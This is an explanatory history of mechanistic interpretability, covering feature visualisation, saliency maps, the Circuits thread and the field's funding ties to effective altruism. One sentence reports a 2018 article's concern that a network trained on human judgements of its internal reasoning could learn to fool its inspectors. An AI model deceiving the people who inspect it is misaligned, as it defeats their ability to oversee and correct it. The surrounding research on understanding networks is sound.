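# The origins of mechanistic interpretability and its relation to effective altruism

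## What mechanistic interpretability and effective altruism are, and what independence would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognisers, translation services and chatbots. Programmers do not write the rules these networks follow. A training procedure produces them as long tables of numbers, and researchers try to work back from the numbers to a procedure that a person can follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research compiled for the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, gives two reasons to want this: more assurance about how AI systems will behave, and some insight into the nature of intelligence.

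Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Since the mid-2010s, its funders have considered work on the risks of advanced AI to be one of those ways. Charities close to the movement have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the term. Many researchers also took up the subject because they worried about an AI catastrophe. The independence claim is that mechanistic interpretability began outside effective altruism and only later drew on its money and people, contrary to what one might infer from these ties.

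### A network small enough to read

Take a network that looks at two neighbouring pixels of a photograph. Its inputs are their brightnesses, say 5 on the left and 3 on the right. Behind the inputs sit two neurons. A neuron is a small sum: it multiplies each number coming in by a fixed number, the weight for that input, adds up the products, and (in a very common design) outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Give one neuron the weights 1 and −1, and the other −1 and 1:

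- Neuron A: (1 × 5) + (−1 × 3) = 2, so it outputs 2.
- Neuron B: (−1 × 5) + (1 × 3) = −2, so it outputs 0.

A last neuron adds these two outputs, each with weight 1, and the network's answer is 2. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. A and B work in parallel on the same inputs and form a layer, whose activations here are the vector (2, 0). Swapping the two pixels changes the vector to (0, 2), but the answer is still 2. With only six weights, the algorithm is easy to see. The network measures how much two pixels differ in brightness, regardless of which is brighter, so it is a crude edge detector.

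A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Raising the left pixel from 5 to 5.1 raises the answer from 2 to 2.1, so the gradient for that pixel is 1. For the right pixel it is −1. Weights have gradients too. Raising neuron A's weight on the left pixel from 1 to 1.01 raises the answer from 2 to 2.05, so that weight's gradient is 5. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's answers with the desired ones over many examples, and each time uses the weights' gradients to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

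Nobody chooses the weights that training produces, which is the main reason a trained network is hard to understand. The edge detector is readable because a person picked its six numbers for a purpose. A large language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, has billions of unlabelled weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe the problem of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, so even a complete list of what activates it may not reveal what it is for. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared the task of understanding such a network to recovering source code from a compiled program.

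Unlike people who study brains, interpretability researchers can change anything inside a network and run it again. In the edge detector, when the pixels are 5 and 3, neuron A's activation is 2. If researchers replace that 2 with 0, the activation A has when the pixels are swapped, the answer drops to 0, so the answer depended on A. Researchers call this test activation patching.

### Four meanings of one term

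Few people would dispute what counts as a mechanistic explanation of the edge detector, but there is considerable disagreement about what counts as one in real research. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", two technical and two cultural.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network, by which some internal quantities produce others on the way from input to output. One example is the induction head, a component of language models. Given the sequence ABABA, some parts of the model find an earlier A, others attend to what came after it, and the model predicts B. This meaning excludes studies that test only inputs and outputs, as well as studies that only correlate activations with properties of the input. Some researchers would also require the complete causal path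 from input to output, which most early work, including the work on induction heads, does not provide.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a strict definition of their own. They define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, after considering a definition based on its social culture, on the principle that science is whatever scientists do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out their four conditions. An explanation must concern the network itself, not the system around it ("model-level"), refer to things that really exist in the network ("ontic"), trace each step in a continuous chain of causes ("causal-mechanistic"), and yield predictions that a test could contradict ("falsifiable").

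Under the broad technical meaning, any research that describes a model's internals qualifies, whether or not it shows that anything causes anything.

The narrow cultural meaning covers the work of a particular community. Under Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, a paper belongs if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the associated alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It does not belong if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main academic society for language processing. The paper's method doesn't matter. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

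Three kinds of study show how much these meanings differ. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of a network's activations. On the edge detector, a probe could tell perfectly whether the left pixel is the brighter one, since neuron A is then active and B is not. Yet the network doesn't use that fact, because its last neuron adds A and B together and so loses the information about which side is brighter. A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input most affect the output. Here it would mark both pixels equally, because their gradients are 1 and −1, and would not show that the two neurons handle separate cases. In the third study, which is hypothetical, a linguist with close ties to the ACL finds the parts of a language model that make a verb agree with its subject and confirms the finding by activation patching.

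| Meaning | Linear probe | Saliency map | Linguist's circuit study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No: it finds a correlation | No: it passes over the layers in between | Yes, though perhaps not on the complete-path standard |
| Broad technical | Yes | Doubtful: the gradients run through the weights, but the picture is of the input | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on the author | Depends on the author | No |
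| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The linguist's study is the most mechanistic of the three in method, yet it is the only one that the narrow cultural meaning clearly excludes.

When and where mechanistic interpretability began depends on how it is defined. If the term covers all interpretability, the field was under way by 2014, when image researchers were already publishing saliency maps. If it means looking inside the model, it includes 2014 work on the layers of image networks and academic probes of language networks from 2016 and 2017. If it requires identifying causes, there are several candidates close together in time. By 2019, language researchers had traced grammar to individual neurons, and many neuron studies of that period used interventions to check their results. In 2020, two academic groups applied activation patching to neural networks, and OpenAI researchers began their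 series on circuits. Only the narrow cultural definition gives a single origin, at OpenAI in 2020, where Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral. They presented their paper at BlackboxNLP, the workshop of the older natural language processing community, and they argue in part that this community reached many results first. The four meanings do not depend on that argument. The technical meanings sort work by its content, so they apply to the question of who had an idea, while the question of whom a movement paid or recruited is about a community.

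### Effective altruism and its funders

The name "effective altruism" is slightly older than this use of "mechanistic". MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates it to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people, including MacAskill, chose it while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill led the drafting of the Centre's definition, under which effective altruism means using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. The definition describes a project and makes no moral claim, so a person can take part without accepting any particular duty to give. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a duty and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. Because there is no creed to subscribe to, outsiders cannot easily tell who belongs.

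Much of effective altruism's early work concerned malaria nets, global poverty and, before long, farm animals. Its interest in AI came largely from neighbouring groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the discussion forum LessWrong. Large-scale funding followed in the mid-2010s. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, by then an important funder, announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within twenty years, and saw very few other donors. Making machine learning more transparent and understandable was one of many technical problems he listed as worth working on.

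Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has helped the couple give away over $4 billion, and Coefficient Giving (2025) claims to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. It is by far the field's largest funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety funding at $409 million, compared with $60 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed Skype founder Jaan Tallinn's money. Another funder, the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX,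 opened in February 2021 and closed when the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

Coefficient Giving can safely be described as close to effective altruism, but a much stronger claim would be risky. MacAskill described Good Ventures as committed to effective altruist principles. But when he listed those who had endorsed the Centre's definition, he included Karnofsky as an individual and expressly excluded Karnofsky's organisation.

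Effective altruism is also not the same thing as concern about AI. Plenty of its money goes to other causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to the global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. And people can fear an AI catastrophe without belonging to the movement, as some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did years before effective altruism had a name. Elon Musk, who never formally joined the movement, was the majority funder of an early grant programme on AI risk at the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute endorsed the Centre's definition, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the effective altruist charities. So a researcher on one of its early grants may have been sponsored by an effective altruist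 charity but paid mostly with money from outside the movement. Still, the overlap between effective altruism and work on AI risk was large. Karnofsky found in 2016 that most groups devoted to AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their people had much experience of mainstream AI research.

### The four premises and the evidence for them

The independence claim breaks into four premises:

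1. The ideas came from outside effective altruism.
2. The founders' motives, pay and publishing were independent of it at the start.
3. Effective altruist money and people arrived later.
4. The work no longer depends on them.

Work can lack any one of these kinds of independence and still have the others. Someone could borrow a technique from neuroscience and develop it on a Google salary because an effective altruist's argument had persuaded them. The ideas and the pay would be independent of effective altruism, but the motive would not.

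The main evidence for premise 1 is who first published an idea, when, and who employed them. An earlier paper from outside the movement proves that the idea could arise without the movement. It does not prove that later researchers read the paper, which requires evidence from their citations or their own accounts of what influenced them.

Assessing Premise 2 requires evidence about motives, pay and publishing venues. The evidence about motives is mostly what people have written or said about themselves. Statements from the time deserve more weight than later recollections, especially from after the FTX collapse, when a tie to effective altruism had become an embarrassment to some. Dated records of employment and grants establish who paid people, and when. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs and forums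 such as LessWrong, in private chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, while academic conference papers were addressed to a wider profession. Venue is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, since people also post on forums because it is quick.

Premise 3 depends on the order of dates, which changes with when the field is taken to have begun. Coefficient Giving dates its AI safety work to 2015. Almost all effective altruist money therefore came after the saliency maps of 2014, but the movement had already been funding AI safety in general for five years when the term "mechanistic interpretability" was coined in 2020. Testing the premise requires knowing when the movement made its first grants for this kind of research specifically, and when the first researchers entered the field through its programmes. Premise 4 depends on who funds the research now and on what would stop if the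 effective altruist funders withdrew, which is harder to establish.

In this report, a person counts as an effective altruist only if they have said they are one; a job or grant is not enough. Nor does a salary from a technology company show that someone had no connection to the movement. Organisations are easier to classify because their income is often public. An organisation counts as EA-funded if its known income has come mainly from funders in or close to effective altruism, whatever its staff believe.

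Grants need particular care as evidence of influence because they often follow ideas. Researchers apply with work they have begun or already want to do, and the funder chooses among them. Karnofsky's plan in 2016 included what he called "shovel-ready" grants, to organisations and researchers already working on AI risk. If a researcher publishes a method in one year and receives a grant the next, the grant cannot have produced the method. Even when the money comes first, it may be hard to say which funder it came from. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main backers of one AI safety research group in 2025. It names Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a fund supported by an AI industry body, so an idea from that group would not have been paid for by a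 single funder.

Grants still matter because they pay for researchers' time and help determine which ideas get a second year of work. Karnofsky's plan also included fellowships to bring more people into the field, and some of those people will have had ideas that they would not have had in another career. This is evidence about growth and dependence, so it bears on premises 3 and 4. A grant would count against premise 1 only if there were further evidence, such as a funder's call for proposals that described a method before anyone had published it, or a researcher's account that the idea came out of the funded programme.

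## Saliency maps and feature visualisation: image research up to 2019

In the 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat and recorded which of them made cells in its visual cortex fire. Researchers who wanted to know what an artificial neuron responds to could do much the same with photographs. Unlike Hubel and Wiesel, they also knew every weight in the network, so they could compute an image that would excite the neuron, a technique now known as feature visualisation.

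### Images that excite a neuron

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the Université de Montréal, kept a trained network's weights fixed and searched for the input x that gives a chosen neuron its highest activation h(x), among all inputs of a fixed length ρ:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The length of an image here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Unless this length is fixed, there is no best image for neuron A of the small edge detector, because its activation is the left pixel minus the right, and a brighter left pixel always raises it. If the length is fixed at 10 and zero stands for mid-grey, the only best image has a bright pixel of about 7 on the left and a dark pixel of about −7 on the right. These values are the neuron's weights, 1 and −1, scaled up.

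The same holds for any neuron in a first layer, so researchers could already interpret first layers by looking at the weights. For deeper neurons, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, moved the image a little in that direction, rescaled it and repeated. Unlike in training, the weights stayed fixed while the pixels changed.

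Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer neuron could easily have had many. Some patterns looked like rough digits, others like corners. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts led to different patterns, and they suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple. They compared it to the study of single neurons in the brain, which they said had similar limitations.

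### The gradient as a map of the image

By 2013 the networks of interest were convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. Researchers trained them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each photograph such a network computes a score for every class, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels by their influence on one of those scores. If S is the score for the class and I(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, the saliency map is

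M(i, j) = | ∂S / ∂I(i, j) |

A pixel's saliency is the size of its gradient, ignoring the sign. For colour images, it is the largest of the three colour channels' gradient sizes. The reasoning starts from a network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so that a pixel's weight measures how much it matters. A deep network is more complicated, but for images close to a given photograph it is well approximated by a weighted sum whose weights are the gradients.

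A hypothetical network gives a three-pixel image a "cat" score of 2 × max(0, p₁ − p₂) + 0.5 × p₃.

- For the pixels (5, 3, 4) the score is 6. The gradients are 2, −2 and 0.5, so the map is (2, 2, 0.5).
- For the pixels (3, 5, 4) the score is 2. The max is now stuck at zero, so the gradients are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the map is (0, 0, 0.5).

The second map gives the first pixel no importance, yet raising that pixel from 3 to 6 would double the score. The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, and a small change to this pixel doesn't affect the score.

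Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, with an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winner's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but it had trained on the objects' locations, while their network had trained only on class labels. They also computed images to represent whole classes by maximising S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the network's score for the class given image I, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the image's length, ‖I‖. Erhan had kept this length fixed instead.

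A few weeks earlier, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) at New York University had started from real photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They picked one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse to recover the part of the photograph that had produced it. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer detector seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that this procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient, except in how it handles neurons that output zero when their total input is negative.

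Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve the best-known image network of 2012. The pictures showed that the first-layer detectors mostly missed medium-sized detail and that the second layer contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. After they made the first-layer detectors smaller and spaced them more closely, the network left the right class out of its top five guesses for 16.5 per cent of photographs, down from 18.1. In another experiment, they slid a grey square across a photograph and watched the output. When the square covered a dog's face but left its ball visible, the network's answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". This tested the causal effect of parts of the input, but it did not show which neurons were responsible.

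### DeepDream and the founding of Distill

Images made by optimisation were still hard to recognise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues added several new penalties to make them clearer in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). The same year, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, who worked at Google, published *Inceptionism* (2015) on the company's research blog. The post showed strange images they had made while trying to find out what image networks detect. The technique became famous as DeepDream, the name under which Google released the code.

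DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a layer, which gives more weight to activations that are already strong. If one neuron's activation is 3 and another's is 1, the gradient pushes the image three times as hard towards the first. A patch of cloud that faintly excites a dog detector therefore becomes more dog-like with every step. The code "grew into a small art movement", as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recalled in another Google post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, while the research behind it continued.

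Chris Olah signed the 2015 post as a software engineering intern. By March 2017 he was a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and was launching the journal Distill with Shan Carter, a software engineer there. The journal published machine learning articles on the web with interactive diagrams, and a few had already appeared, starting in 2016. In *Distill*, their launch announcement, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that existing journals and conferences could not publish such diagrams, so people who made them received no academic credit.

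They called Distill an independent organisation and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of a start-up investor, as collaborators. In OpenAI's announcement of *Distill*, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote that Karpathy would sit on the steering committee and Brockman would help fund a prize. DeepMind's post announced that DeepMind would also sponsor the prize and that Shakir Mohamed would sit on the committee.

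Distill was open and peer-reviewed, but Carter and Olah edited it, so someone else had to handle the review when they submitted their own work. Two of their colleagues at Google did this for the first two of the three articles described below, Ian Goodfellow for the first and Justin Gilmer for the second. Phillip Isola, an academic at MIT, handled the third.

### From single neurons to a map of a layer

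Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, organised eight years of tricks into one account. Nearly all of the methods fit the form

maximise a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the activation of a neuron, a group of neurons or a class score, and R(x) measures how unnatural the image is. Without the second term the result is mostly noise: fine, meaningless speckle that excites the neuron strongly but never occurs in photographs. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why. Part of the cause seems to be that many layers skip positions or keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the gradient reaches the pixels unevenly, in a checkerboard pattern.

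A roughness penalty changes which image scores highest. If a speckled image has an activation of 10 and a roughness of 8, and a smoother one has an activation of 9 and a roughness of 2, then with λ at 0.5 the smoother image scores 8 and the speckled one 6. But penalising roughness also discourages real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third uses a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second network. *Feature Visualization* relied mainly on the small random shifts, and on a change of coordinates that stopped fine detail from dominating each step.

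A clear image of what activates a neuron can still be misleading. One neuron in GoogLeNet, the Google image network used throughout the article, seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which showed that the neuron responded mostly to fur. It also responded to a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis, and that combinations of neurons, or directions in the space of activations, might be better. They said they had "almost no clue" how to choose those directions.

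Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined feature visualisation with saliency in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They argued that a single pixel means little by itself, and that knowing it mattered for "Labrador retriever" does not explain why. So they used the gradient to estimate how much each neuron inside the network contributed to the class score. The estimate is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, so an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 give a contribution of 2. With a feature visualisation next to each number, a reader can see, for example, that a detector for floppy ears raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

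They did the same between one hidden layer and the next, to see which simpler detectors fed a more complex one. This is close to the later work on circuits, but it describes one photograph at a time. They conceded that recent research had found many attribution methods unreliable. But they thought attribution was safe between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to a weighted sum, and in their experience the results were steadier for high-level features than for pixels.

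In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) expanded the analysis from one photograph to a million. They recorded the activation vector at one random position in each photograph and arranged the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid and made a feature visualisation of the average vector in each cell. The atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

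The researchers also used the atlas to predict the network's mistakes. When comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, the method worked about two times in five. Purpose-built attacks are far more reliable, but a person found these patches by looking at the atlas. The atlas's main drawback is that averaging hides how individual neurons combine, and it contains only the patterns of activity that the chosen photographs produce.

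### Counting the interpretable neurons

The Distill articles contain many striking neurons, some of them hand-picked. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), a group at MIT, wanted to count how many detectors in a network matched human concepts. For *Network Dissection*, they collected images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared, such as lamps, wheels, grass or the colour red. For each detector, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then divided the area where the two sets of marks overlapped by the total area that either covered. If a detector's marks cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 80, and 30 pixels are in both, the score is 30 / 150, or 0.2.

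Any score above 0.04 counted as a match. That is a low bar, because two regions of 100 pixels each pass it by sharing only 8 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is better for comparing networks than for measuring absolute shares.

In a separate evaluation of the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, human raters accepted an earlier, hand-written description for 194 of 256 detectors, or 76 per cent. For those 194, they accepted 71 per cent of the labels chosen by the automatic method, while a second group of raters accepted 91 per cent of the hand-written ones. The method did worse in the first layer, at 37 per cent, because its list of concepts had few words for simple shapes and textures.

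Bau and colleagues then replaced the 256 detectors with 256 random combinations of them, chosen to preserve all the information, so that a suitably adjusted network would give exactly the same answers. The combinations matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original detectors had. Earlier work had found single neurons no more meaningful than random combinations, which would make it pointless to study neurons one by one. This experiment suggests instead that training tends to align concepts with individual neurons. *Feature Visualization* reached an intermediate conclusion, that random combinations often looked meaningful, but less often than neurons did.

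### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps that look convincing, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph, depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights of an image network with random numbers, one block of layers after another from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps each time. By the end all the trained weights were gone, so a map that still looked the same could not have depended on what the network had learned.

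In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than chance on new images. A useful saliency map from this network should differ from one produced by a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient of Simonyan and colleagues passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. This popular variant of the gradient method gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as the gradient travels back through the layers, but the pictures hardly changed as Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the weights. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and GradCAM together, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

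Methods that multiply the gradient by the input had mixed results. When the weights were randomised, the signs in their maps became random almost at once, but the outline of the bird stayed visible. For example, a row of four pixels with values (0, 9, 9, 0) could represent a bright object on a black background. Random gradients of (2, −1, 3, −2) give the map (0, −9, 27, 0), and gradients of (−3, 2, 1, 1) give (0, 18, 9, 0). Both maps show where the object is, because multiplying a black pixel's value of zero by any gradient gives zero.

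Defenders of the failed methods questioned the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. The experiments used images containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a different map for a network with random weights, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. The paper also points out that nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. The experiments are good evidence against the charge that guided backpropagation always ignores the network, but for an ordinary photograph of one bird, the maps from a trained network and one with randomised weights can still look alike.

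The weight test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image classifier in the same way to show that its maps reflected what it had learned. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, such doubts about saliency maps also formed the background to Olah's choice of the word "mechanistic" in 2020. The criticism did not come from a rival camp, since Goodfellow and Gilmer, who co-authored *Sanity Checks*, had handled the reviews of the first two Distill articles.

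### Who paid for the image research

| Work | Where the researchers worked | Support they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, 2009 | Université de Montréal | None stated |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | New York University | US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research, a Sloan Fellowship |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | University of Oxford | European Research Council; a processor from NVIDIA |
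| Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2015 | Google | Google staff and an intern |
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | MIT | National Science Foundation, a US defence fellowship, an MIT initiative, Toyota, Google, Amazon, NVIDIA, Facebook |
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | Google | No grant named |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018 | Mainly Google Brain | No grant named; thanks to Google Brain's leaders |
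| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Google Brain and Berkeley | Google's residency programme, for Adebayo |
| *Activation Atlases*, 2019 | Google and collaborators | No grant named |

No effective altruist funder appears in the table, and both basic techniques, the computed image and the saliency map, were published before Open Philanthropy took up AI safety. This is strong evidence for premise 1 in image research, and it is stronger still because *Feature Visualization* credits Erhan and colleagues with its core idea.

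The motive for the work is less clear by 2018. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues thank six people for conversations about interpretability and safety, two of whom, Daniel Dewey and Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy. The article ends with the hope of "building fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". It also discusses training a network on human judgements of its internal reasoning, and the risk that the network might learn to fool the people inspecting it. Concern about AI safety was clearly present in the work while Google was paying for it, but it is a less likely source of the techniques. In their contribution statement, Olah and colleagues trace many of the article's ideas to Mordvintsev, who had built the first demonstrations in 2015.

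## Circuits: from single features to algorithms read off the weights

By 2019, researchers could make a picture of what excites a neuron deep inside an image network, but the picture did not explain how the network computes the neuron's response. The response depends on the network's weights, which hardly anyone studied beyond the first layer, where they apply directly to pixels. A weight in a later layer connects two neurons, so its value can't be interpreted without knowing what those neurons do.

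In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah, by then at OpenAI, showed a program in which every variable had a name, such as `is_curve` or `is_wheel`, but question marks in place of a definition. Feature visualisation had supplied the names, but researchers had to read the weights to find the definitions.

### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had set out the programme earlier that year in *Zoom In*, the first of a series of short articles in Distill known as the Circuits thread. Most of the thread is about InceptionV1, another name for the GoogLeNet network of the earlier Distill articles. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one. *Zoom In* makes three claims:

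1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

A feature is a function that gives one number for each input. It is often a single neuron, but it can be any weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, called a direction. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. If n₁ and n₂ are directions in neighbouring layers, and W is the table of weights between those layers, the weight between the two features is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. For two single neurons, this is one entry in the table. If a feature is the sum of two neurons, and their weights to a neuron in the next layer are 2 and −1, the weight from the feature to that neuron is 2 − 1 = 1.

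Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They said that others had already suggested versions of their own first and third claims, which leaves the second as the main new one.

### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

Researchers disagreed about the first claim in 2020. Some thought it almost trivial that networks contain meaningful neurons. Others had published evidence that image networks rely mostly on texture, or that people had misread the neurons that seemed to track an object.

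Olah and colleagues answered with three examples. A curve detector responds to curves at a particular angle, so it is only slightly more complex than the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepted. A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its patch of the image is finely detailed and the other is smooth, as at the outline of an object against a blurred background. The team had not anticipated this detector, which is evidence against the suspicion that researchers find only what they expect. The third, a dog head detector from a later layer, responds to dog heads facing in any direction.

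Some neurons don't fit the simplest form of the claim, such as one from *Feature Visualization* that responds to both cats and cars. Images made to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which have no common element that would explain the response. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major problem for reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

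Olah gave an example in his text for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for research proposals. An auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron has probably found bias. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what the auditor has found.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that polysemantic neurons became a roadblock for the project. The paper applied a sparse autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method found curve detectors that the original team had missed, and it showed that some neurons that had made no sense individually contribute to interpretable features. These results support the claim that features are directions, but they count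 against the team's habit of starting from single neurons.

Researchers also disagree about what "feature" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, still calls the concept "central yet elusive". Some researchers mean a characteristic of the input, while others mean any measurable property, whether or not a person could recognise it. On the broader meaning, almost anything in a network is a feature, so the first claim is close to empty.

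### Reading a car detector from its weights

A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and colleagues traced its inputs to detectors for car parts in earlier layers, and found that it responds to windows at the top of the image patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. The network is convolutional, so the connection between two detectors is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The earlier detector excites the later one from positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it from positions where the weight is negative.

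A simplified car detector, with invented weights, needs only two positions:

| Earlier detector | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

Suppose each earlier detector outputs 1 where it finds its part and 0 elsewhere.

- An upright car has windows at the top, and its body and wheels at the bottom. The total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.
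- An upside-down car has wheels and body at the top, and windows at the bottom. The total is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0.
- A bicycle has only wheels at the bottom, for a total of 2.

The signs and positions of the weights can explain why the neuron responds to upright cars but not upside-down ones. A list of the parts that excite it can't, because both cars have the same parts. The weights also let researchers predict that swapping the two columns would make the neuron respond to upside-down cars and ignore upright ones.

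In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than forming an improved car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability had no agreed standard of evidence. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies of human users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

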